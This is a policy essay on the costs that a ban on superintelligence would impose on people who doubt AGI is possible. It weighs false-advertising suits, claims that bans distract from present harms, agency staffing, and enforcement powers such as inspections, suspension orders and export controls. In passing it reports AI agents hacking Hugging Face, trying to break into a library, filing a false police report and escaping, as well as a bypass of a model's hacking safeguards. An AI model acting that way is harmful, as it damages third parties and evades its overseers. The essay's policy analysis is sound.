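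Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on company leaders' statements. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, and that "great companies" would be created in the meantime, as well as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". This tactic is sensible because American courts usually let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements as evidence. It also makes hype riskier, since a company that boasts about how dangerous its product could be gives its opponents evidence.

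Some warnings, however, are not boasts. The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which the company warned that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Companies list such risks partly because investors who lose money can sue over dangers they were not told about.

The plaintiffs write of these warnings, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", and add that science and independent experts support the companies' claims. A skeptic who agreed with everything else in the suit would have trouble endorsing that statement. The plaintiffs could have argued that the companies must accept the consequences of their own warnings without saying whether the warnings are true.

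The complaint begins with the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which agents tried to break into a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge could act on those incidents without deciding whether anyone will ever build AGI.

### Suing over claims of AGI

The California law behind the suit covers misleading advertising and fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful ones. A skeptic could therefore use it to argue nearly the opposite case, that the companies are making money from a fantasy. A private plaintiff would need to have lost money or property because of the companies' claims, perhaps by buying a product because they believed them. If the plaintiff won, the company would lose credibility, which is what a skeptic worried about hype wants.

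Monroe (2026) writes in *The AGI Inquisition* that when OpenAI released Astra, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the age of AGI had begun.

American regulators have already acted against smaller exaggerations. In 2024 two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had misled people about their use of AI. The same year the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A claim to have built AGI is similar but much broader, because it covers most intellectual work instead of one profession.

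Advertisers in the United States need a reasonable basis for factual claims, and the FTC does not have to prove that they meant to deceive anyone. It could ask a company that advertises AGI for the tests behind the claim. Similarly, the US patent office can ask inventors who claim perpetual motion for a working model, but it does not stop them from trying to build such a machine.

Almost anything could count as a working model of AGI. If the term has no precise meaning, as Hanna and Bender think, nobody can prove that a company has not built it. OpenAI could pick a definition that Astra meets, and the mathematical proofs and day-long programming tasks of 2026 would help its case. Regulators might do better to require any company that advertises AGI to state its definition and publish the test results. This would not settle what AGI is, but it would let customers see how much the company was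 claiming.

Predictions would be harder to challenge. A company that says it expects to build AGI by 2030 has not misstated a fact, and American securities law protects many forecasts that come with suitable warnings, though not those made in an initial public offering. Even there, investors suing over a forecast would generally have to show that the company did not believe it or had left out important facts about its basis. Newport says his conversations with people connected to OpenAI and Anthropic have increasingly convinced him that the companies' futurist beliefs are sincere. If so, the companies have a good defence against a charge of fraud.

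Laws against false claims would also not stop a company from running dangerous agents if it advertised them honestly, and they would not protect a skeptic who turned out to be wrong about AGI. Regulators would also have to be careful about how they treat warnings. Coxon was not selling anything, and if companies or officials could sue employees for exaggerating a danger, employees who knew of a real one might keep quiet. A regulator could reduce that risk by pursuing only claims that companies make in advertisements and to investors.

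## Whether a ban draws regulators away from present harms

AI already harms people without being superintelligent. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because a face-recognition program had matched an old photograph of him to security footage of a thief. He was innocent. Some skeptics fear that a government busy banning a machine they think is impossible will neglect people like Williams.

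Critics who say a ban would distract regulators from present harms may mean that talk of superintelligence makes the public care less about those harms, or that a ban would use up lawmakers' time, expert staff and money. People often conflate these claims, but either could be true without the other. For example, voters could care about face recognition as much as ever while the officials who should be regulating it spend the year tracking AI chips to enforce the ban.

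An editorial in the journal *Nature* made this complaint in 2023, before the bills were introduced, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both. The House of Lords has also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and child abuse images, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. People who think both dangers are real can easily agree to care about both, but a skeptic who thinks AGI is impossible needs some other reason to spend any effort on its dangers.

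### What alarming headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

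Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them worry less about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did. In the last and largest experiment, participants thought present harms much more likely than catastrophes.

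In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and there was no such drop in the third experiment. It was probably due to chance, though a small effect is still possible.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. They are much weaker evidence about governments, which have limited budgets. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a minister can't spend the same million pounds on both. The first two experiments did ask people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the article's test of distraction relies on the ratings. The participants were also members of the public who had just read a few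 headlines, so their responses may not show how officials would act after two years of meetings about extinction. Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, still describes the question as contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Their claim is about institutions, and the review notes that the Zurich findings don't settle what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

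Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say the results support this. If they are right, the warnings are too weak to draw much attention away from other issues, and stop advocates have a practical reason to keep talking about jobs. But they were writing in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the warnings may be more persuasive now.

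### Lawmakers' time

The campaign for a ban has taken up little of Parliament's time so far. Alex Sobel introduced his bill in a speech of about ten minutes, and the Lords debate of January 2026 lasted about an hour. lgonza and a co-author, members of a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, count a little over 160 meetings between ControlAI and British politicians from December 2024 to May 2026. If each meeting took an hour, the total is about four working weeks, shared among many politicians.

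In British transparency records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, the same two writers found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. They admit that the comparison is uneven, since ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers. They also have an obvious interest in the result. Still, a skeptic who worries about how ministers spend their time should probably look first at the companies.

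A ban that a government adopted would take far more time than one it ignored. Big bills do compete. The US House of Representatives passed a climate bill in June 2009, but the Senate spent much of the next nine months on health care and never voted on it. (The climate bill had other problems too.)

A ban would displace a law on present harms, though, only if that law would otherwise have passed. Cappelletti notes that Congress has struggled to agree even on less sweeping AI rules. A Congress ready to ban superintelligence would be much keener on regulating AI than this one, and might well pass both. It might also pass the ban, declare that it had dealt with AI, and move on.

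Bernie Sanders is a useful test case because he sponsored a different AI bill six months before the ban. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the Senate in March, would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects. Those laws would have to make the government check, before approving AI products for release, that they did not threaten workers' health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share the companies' wealth with the public, stop new data centres from raising anyone's electricity bill, and let nearby communities refuse them. Until then, the Energy Secretary would report every three months on each data centre's water use, emissions, noise and wages.

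The bill's opening findings include both kinds of fear. They quote the head of Ford on the loss of white-collar jobs, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. Sanders's fear of superintelligence evidently didn't stop him from writing a bill about electricity costs.

The September bill is much narrower than the March bill and leaves out jobs and water. Sanders probably wanted separate bills for separate aims, since the March bill remained before Congress, though a critic could say that his focus on superintelligence had displaced those issues from his legislation within six months. Axios also reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon, who signed the superintelligence statement, have found common cause against data centres, so at least one alliance covers both superintelligence and data centres.

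But Sanders had campaigned for workers for decades before he took up superintelligence, so he was unlikely to forget them. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would count many lawmakers' bills and speeches on present harms before and after they endorsed a ban, and compare them with those of similar colleagues who did not endorse one.

### Experts and budgets

The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would have the broad aim of protecting the public from the dangers of AI, but the specific tasks in Sanders and Casar's early summary all concern the most advanced systems. The department would monitor them for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Roll Call adds that it would work with the State Department on international agreements. None of this would have helped Robert Williams, because a face-recognition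 program does harm by misidentifying people, which is not a dangerous ability in this sense.

The department would also be in a hurry to hire. The bill's pause on advanced AI would last until the department was running and had set clear rules, so some of the world's richest companies would press the government to get it working. Few people can examine an advanced model, and AI companies pay them far more than any government does. Other agencies would be an obvious place to recruit.

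How much a ban would set back work on present harms depends on whether the people enforcing it could have done that work instead. Checking a landlord's tenant-screening software for racial bias takes statisticians and discrimination lawyers, who are not usually the people who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Suppose the department enforcing the ban hired 500 people, 50 of them from agencies that deal with fraud and discrimination. If AGI is impossible, the loss is the work those 50 would have done, minus anything useful that all 500 do in their new jobs. The loss could be large, or the useful work could outweigh what was given up.

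A ban would draw more staff away from present harms if Congress passed it without new money, because existing agencies would have to enforce it with the staff they had. After the September 2001 attacks, the FBI moved more than a thousand agents from ordinary crime to terrorism, and it opened far fewer criminal cases in the following years. That move may have been right because terrorism was a real threat, but a skeptic would see no such justification for moving fraud investigators to work on superintelligence.

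Lord Stevenson of Balmacara raised a British version of this problem in the January debate. He said that Ofcom, the online safety regulator, had yet to meet the high expectations that came with the Online Safety Act, and that it was hard to see how it could find the "bandwidth" for superintelligence as well (Hansard). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that Ofcom had recruited expert teams and was getting the resources it needed.

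Britain has mostly avoided the conflict by giving the two jobs to different bodies. Lloyd explained that existing regulators deal with most AI where people use it, so the data protection regulator handles privacy and the financial regulator handles banks. The AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 advanced models by January 2026, and one of its priorities was tracking abilities that might help AI evade human control. It also supports a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under control.

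The institute's work has narrowed in one respect without any ban. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it also set up a team there to study present harms from criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images.

In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the American institute had similarly removed both "AI fairness" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of its outside partners. The administration disliked both and dropped them together. If concern about advanced AI had drawn effort away from present harms, one would have expected safety to gain while fairness lost out.

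An institution can also give more attention to advanced AI under a law that bans nothing. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft published by Representative Lori Trahan's office, would give the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a permanent legal basis. It would do so in a part about frontier models and catastrophic risk.

### The Federal Trade Commission

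While Congress argued about new laws, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was using a power it has had since 1938 to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had begun investigating both companies that summer over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on privacy policies and safety incidents. In October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

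The campaign for a ban did not stop the US Federal Trade Commission from looking into children's chatbots, privacy and escaped agents within about a year. That is weak evidence about an actual ban, which, unlike a campaign, would give officials new duties. The agency also has limited staff, so investigators looking into a hacking agent have less time for romance scams.

The inquiries do show that the word "present" has become hard to apply. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, someone has been harmed, and even a skeptic like Newport wants the break-in investigated.

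### Resilience instead of a ban

Skeptics can oppose a ban and still think governments should act. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation called STABL and set out a different programme. They expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure it, so they are not skeptics in the strict sense. But they think the slow pace at which people and organisations change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the technology will. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case at greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate species.

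Kapoor and colleagues want policy to centre on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also want to reform institutions so that people get AI's benefits. Even if AI discovers a drug quickly, for instance, patients still wait years for clinical trials, so they ask how regulators could test drugs faster. They complain that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics concentrate on slowing the growth of AI's abilities because they share the industry leaders' belief that those abilities decide everything.

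Infrastructure is a more concrete example. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core of America's critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A water company might respond by keeping enough trained staff to run its pumps by hand. That would help after an attack by a hacking agent or an ordinary software fault, so even someone certain that AGI is impossible can support it. Most of the technology experts who answered a 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center wanted institutions to lead a coordinated effort to build resilience.

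A ban would not obviously take much away from this programme. The people who run water systems and approve drugs don't work for an AI department, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that slowing change can provide valuable time. A supporter of a ban could reasonably reply that a country would use the pause to get its water companies ready.

The precursor rules are more of a problem. Defenders need AI that finds security flaws, but ControlAI's draft would make it a crime for the firm in Leeds to train such an agent for hospitals. The rules might also obstruct tests of what AI can do. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, and in the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. But both bills restrict automated AI research, so a researcher who had an agent attempt it to see whether it failed would at least need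 legal advice. If that deterred researchers, skeptics would lose some of the best evidence for their own view.

### Whether one law can do both

Stop advocates reply that worries about AI usually support each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, argues that this should be the default assumption, though it concedes that people sometimes use one worry to dismiss another. Someone who distrusts AI companies over jobs is more likely to distrust them over extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument step by step and finds gaps in it. For example, it questions whether talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since ChatGPT may have caused both. It accepts that company bosses could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves,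 but that would be a reason to distrust the bosses and has little to do with a ban.

Advocates can also point to bills that cover both kinds of harm. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes both a loss of control and a significant erosion of civil liberties or markets, according to CongressDocket's summary. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the text on congress.wiki. The bill is not a ban, but a ban would need similar systems for testing and enforcement.

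The bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless Congress approves a different definition. The program that misidentified Robert Williams would have needed a tiny fraction of that, and a tenant-screening program may need less computing than a video game. The bill could therefore address a threat to civil liberties from a giant model but miss the programs whose errors have already put people in jail. Sanders' data centre bill avoids this problem because its approval requirement covers AI products of any size.

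Advocates also reply that new oversight staff would be worth employing even if AGI never came. This is clearly true of some staff. Officials who stopped companies from releasing agents that launch unauthorised cyberattacks would protect real businesses, and they could share what they learned with the FTC. The claim is much less true of officials who negotiate treaties against superintelligence or prepare to destroy one, so the skeptic would be funding the whole department but benefiting from only part of its work.

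The skeptic's remaining objection is to how a ban is staffed and funded. An unfunded ban would force regulators to choose between pursuing fraud and policing a machine that may never exist, and even a funded one could hire away people whom smaller agencies would struggle to replace. Congress could reduce the damage by giving the FTC and the civil rights agencies extra money in the same act to refill their posts. Sanders and Casar's summary includes a corporate death penalty but no such funding.

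## The enforcement powers a ban gives to governments

An agency with too few staff to do its work well can still have the legal power to close a company. Of a ban's drawbacks, these enforcement powers depend least on whether AGI is possible. Inspectors would have the right to enter a building as soon as the law took effect, even if there were nothing inside to find. Under ControlAI's draft, that would be three months after the bill received Royal Assent. By contrast, the research that a ban prevented might have come to nothing, and investors might ignore the ban.

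Enforcement powers may do almost no harm if officials use them sparingly and well. A skeptic who trusts the government might therefore not worry about them, while one who distrusts it might think they are the best reason to oppose a ban. Much depends on what officials could do on their own authority and who could overrule them.

### Registers and inspections

Suppose the security firm in Leeds rents its chips from a cloud company. Section 12 of the draft lets the Home Secretary put that company on a public list of regulated suppliers. The company must then keep a register of its customers, hand it over on request and report regularly on how much of its capacity the largest customers use. The Home Secretary can add a company to the list by sending a notice with reasons, but needs Parliament's approval to remove one.

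Any supplier, listed or not, must also report a customer it suspects of using its chips for an offence under the Act. British banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering. They and other businesses file more than 800,000 reports a year, partly because a bank is far more likely to get into trouble for reporting too little than too much. Cloud companies would probably be just as cautious. Since the draft seems to make it an offence to train a hacking agent, the firm in Leeds would be one of the first customers they reported.

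Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary may use the registers only to carry out the Act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it. This is a valuable limit. In 2008 Poole council, in Dorset, used surveillance powers better known for catching terrorists and serious criminals to follow a family for about three weeks, to check whether they really lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully. The draft sets up no tribunal to hear complaints if officials use the registers for other purposes.

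A report from the cloud company might lead to an inspection in Leeds. Under section 25, the Home Secretary, not a judge, authorises inspections. The Home Secretary needs no suspicion if the premises belong to a listed supplier or to a developer with monitoring duties under the draft. For other premises, there must be reasonable grounds to suspect someone of developing superintelligence or pursuing an accelerant. Inspectors must come at a reasonable time, show their authority and stay out of private homes. They must also consider how to limit disruption and protect legally privileged information.

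Once inside, they can copy records, demand explanations and test the firm's agent. They can tell the engineers not to watch the test and forbid the firm to keep the detailed results. This secrecy makes sense because a firm that knew the test could train its system to pass. But it also means that a firm might have to stop work because of a test it had never seen.

Inspection without a warrant is nothing new in Britain. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, factory inspectors can enter a workplace without one and make people answer questions. Prosecutors cannot use those answers against the person who gave them, however. ControlAI's draft allows officials to use what they learn in an inspection to prosecute offences under the Act, and it has no exception for answers that people had to give. (A court might exclude such answers anyway, to keep the trial fair.)

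### Orders to stop work

After the inspection, the Home Secretary could give the firm a suspension notice under section 26, ordering it to stop an activity or the use of particular equipment. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the firm has broken the law, is breaking it or is likely to. There must also be reason to believe that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The test is what the Home Secretary reasonably believes, even if a skeptic would put that risk at zero. The notice must state its grounds and duration, but the draft sets no maximum duration.

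Section 29 lets the Home Secretary give a firm an emergency direction even if the firm has done nothing wrong and is not likely to. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe that a precursor skill in the firm's system has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security. The direction can require the firm to stop work or take any other step the Home Secretary considers necessary and proportionate. It must set out the evidence, and the Home Secretary must consider whether something less restrictive would do. It lasts at most six months. The Home Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must review it and give Parliament a statement of reasons each time.

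Oddly, the emergency power has more safeguards than the ordinary one. A minister who didn't want to explain a decision to Parliament could issue a suspension notice instead, as long as there was some reason to expect a breach. The offences are broad enough that the minister could easily find such a reason in the case of the firm in Leeds. Anyone who disobeys either order without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years.

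The draft gives the firm no right of appeal against either order, and no compensation if the order was a mistake. The firm could still ask the High Court for judicial review, but the judge would decide whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally, and would not normally decide whether the minister was right. By contrast, if a factory inspector orders an employer to stop dangerous work, the employer can ask an employment tribunal to decide whether the inspector was right. Judicial review is also slow and expensive, and a firm of thirty people that cannot sell its main product might go out of business before the hearing.

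To protect people who come forward, the draft requires the Home Secretary to make rules that let developers report accidents without fear of prosecution, and to set up a scheme for whistle-blowers. But those rules are due within six months of Royal Assent, while the offences begin after three. An engineer who discovered in the fourth month that a model had unexpectedly learned to hack might have good reason to keep quiet until the rules were in place.

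ControlAI could fix most of these problems in a page or two by adding an appeal to a tribunal, a maximum length for suspension notices and a later start date for the offences. These changes would not weaken the ban much, because an order could stay in force during an appeal.

Alex Sobel has also proposed a broader emergency power, in an amendment to a separate bill on cyber security. It would let a minister order British data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI, which worked on it with him. More than ten MPs from several parties support it. The power might be useful to a country under attack from a swarm of hacking agents. But many data centres also serve hospitals, shops and banks, so a minister who used it by mistake could quickly do a lot of damage.

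### The American agency

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill would give the new AI agency cabinet rank and a board of AI experts to advise it. The president can fire cabinet members at will. If Congress passed the bill now, Sanders' supporters would be giving authority over the AI industry to President Trump, and later to his successors.

The summary proposes a maximum prison sentence of 20 years and compares it to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, it proposes the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes as forcible shutdown and legal dissolution.

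An appeal court can't restore a collapsed company as easily as it can free a prisoner. In 2002 an American jury convicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice by destroying documents about the energy company Enron. Andersen gave up auditing public companies, and nearly all of its 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Andersen had collapsed because its clients left, not because a court ordered it to dissolve. An AI company facing possible dissolution might lose its customers in the same way before a trial began.

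Even companies that try to obey the law would have something to fear from a ban, because the leading models they already sell would not clearly be legal. The summary's definition of superintelligence arguably covers those models, and so does the precursor rule in the finished bill, as Reason describes it. Prosecutors would presumably leave most of those companies alone, but a company that depends on a prosecutor's judgment has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government.

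### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

American officials have already used a broad power against an AI company without a ban. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

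The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something and requires no public consultation. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards meant to stop Fable from helping hackers. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. As far as the company could tell, the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

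Outsiders can't easily judge who was right about the danger, and the legal case was also doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether a company exports a model when foreign users receive only its answers and not the model itself.

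Many people suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The company had been arguing with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model seriously frightened officials and suspects they were trying to hurt a company they disliked. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies later that month, apparently at the government's request. If so, officials were not worried only about Anthropic.

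The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos. The two sides had agreed these terms in private, so other companies learned little about how to avoid the same treatment.

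The rules have not become much clearer since. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

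This is good evidence for the skeptic's fear that officials will stretch a power beyond its original purpose. The Commerce Department regulates exports, yet its letter led Anthropic to withdraw a product from people inside the United States. The episode is much weaker evidence against passing a ban, because the government acted without one. Congress could reduce officials' discretion by writing a clear law and making it the only legal way to stop a model. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

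The Atlantic Council article suggests that such a process might require the government to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a model, and to send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The table compares this proposal with the two orders in ControlAI's draft.

| | Suspension notice (section 26) | Emergency direction (section 29) | Atlantic Council proposal |
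|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Grounds | Grounds and evidence | Written finding of broad, continuing harm |
| Longest period | No limit | Six months, renewable | 30 days, renewable with new evidence |
| Report to legislature | None | On renewal | Within 48 hours |
| Appeal | None | None | Yes |

On paper, ControlAI's draft would restrain a minister more than the law restrained the Commerce Department in June, because the minister would have to state the grounds for both types of order. But Fable was back after 19 days, while an emergency direction under the draft could last for months before Parliament learned the reasons for it.

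A time limit also gives limited protection, because a legislature can keep renewing the powers. After the IRA killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs in November 1974, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. The Act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for about 25 years and then passed a permanent law. People could at least see when terrorism declined, but they could not see a decline in the threat from a superintelligence that never existed.

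### Who may study the forbidden systems

Dean Ball objects that a ban would create a monopoly. In his debate with Max Tegmark, which The Cognitive Revolution transcribed, he argued that under a ban only a "specially sanctioned group" could build what was needed to find out whether a superintelligence was safe. He feared that this group might become a global cartel run by governments, which could itself be dangerous.

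How well Ball's description fits depends on the proposal. ControlAI's draft authorizes no such group. Its prohibitions bind the government as well as companies, so a minister could not legally set up a secret laboratory to build the prohibited systems. Tegmark's approval scheme would let any company apply. The description fits MIRI's treaty better. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the treaty's restrictions might be a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge of the treaty.

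Even if superintelligence is impossible, a ban could give some governments a valuable monopoly on the other things it restricts. If only a few approved laboratories could train hacking agents, for example, their governments would have an advantage over every company and country that could not. Those governments would also control much of the evidence about what AI can do. A skeptic who wanted to show that superintelligence was a fantasy would have to ask the inspectors for their results, and the inspectors would have an incentive not to report that they had found nothing to worry about, because that finding would be a reason to abolish the inspectorate.

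Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help an authoritarian government, since it would centralise AI infrastructure and track researchers. But they argue that the present course is much worse. If a company learned to build and control a superintelligence, they write, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power, with little public oversight. They think a monitored halt is safer, especially if several countries share control and officials work within narrow limits.

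That is a strong reply to someone who thinks superintelligence is possible. It does not lower the premium, which by definition counts only the effects of a ban in a world where those ten people never get superintelligence. A skeptic might accept a weaker version of the argument. A few companies already run agents that have broken into other people's computers, and without a law their executives decide how much risk strangers should bear. But a law on dangerous agents would deal with that, and its inspectors would be looking for systems that already exist.

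### Countries that refuse

A ban in one country does little to stop another country from building the banned machine, so both bills include international measures. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, the same tool that the Commerce Department used in June. ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on it at least twice a year. The worldwide ban should include measures to "induce" countries to join, which could mean anything from trade deals to sanctions.

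MIRI's treaty is much more specific. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, tip-offs and electricity-use data. Groups of chips above the treaty's size limit would have to go to monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later replace some of these visits.

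Governments would also monitor people with the skills to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of such people, which makes it practical to interview them and gather intelligence on them. Scher and colleagues want the methods to be non-invasive, and they cite as a precedent the extensive surveillance the US government already conducts, including of Americans. This shows that such monitoring is feasible, but it may not reassure people who dislike existing surveillance.

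If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that members may then need to use military force against a country determined to press ahead, and that saving humanity would justify even a war. They want governments to make this threat very clear in advance so that nobody has to carry it out. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

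They expect few countries to refuse, because any leader who understood the danger would want to join. They think the holdouts would be leaders who "simply don't understand the threat", which also describes skeptics. A president persuaded by Landgrebe and Smith would see no reason to let foreign inspectors into the country's data centres, and might face sanctions or bombing for trying to build something the president believes cannot exist. If superintelligence is impossible, a war that prevented no disaster would be by far the most harmful result of the ban.

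War would also be one of the least likely harms of a ban. Neither bill authorises military action, so a skeptic can support either without agreeing to a war. But a stop advocate who believes that any country's superintelligence would kill everyone is unlikely to be satisfied with a ban that other countries can ignore.

### The record of chemical and nuclear inspections

Stop advocates point out that countries already accept intrusive inspections for other dangerous technologies. British chemical companies have had them since 1997, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to UK government guidance, the country declares its relevant sites each year, and international inspectors visit some of them. The American Chemical Society reports that inspectors had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries by June 2014. The routine visits are cooperative, and inspectors check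 what a site has declared rather than look for crimes.

Chemical manufacturing has easily survived all this. If AI inspections resembled these visits, most skeptics would have little to object to beyond some lost working days. The supplier registers in section 12 are fairly similar, because they also cover declared quantities of something officials can count.

ControlAI named its section 25 visits after the "challenge inspection", a much stronger power in the Convention. Any member country can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another at short notice, and the inspected country cannot refuse. No country demanded one in the Convention's first 25 years, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the rules. The OPCW, which enforces the Convention, must still stay ready to conduct one, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge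 Inspection* (2022).

This is not very reassuring, because a government inspecting a firm in its own country would face none of the obstacles to a challenge inspection. A country that demands a challenge inspection risks a diplomatic quarrel, embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and a demand for an inspection in return. A three-quarters majority of the treaty's executive council can also block the request within 12 hours.

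Countries have also sometimes chosen force instead of inspections. A week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection.

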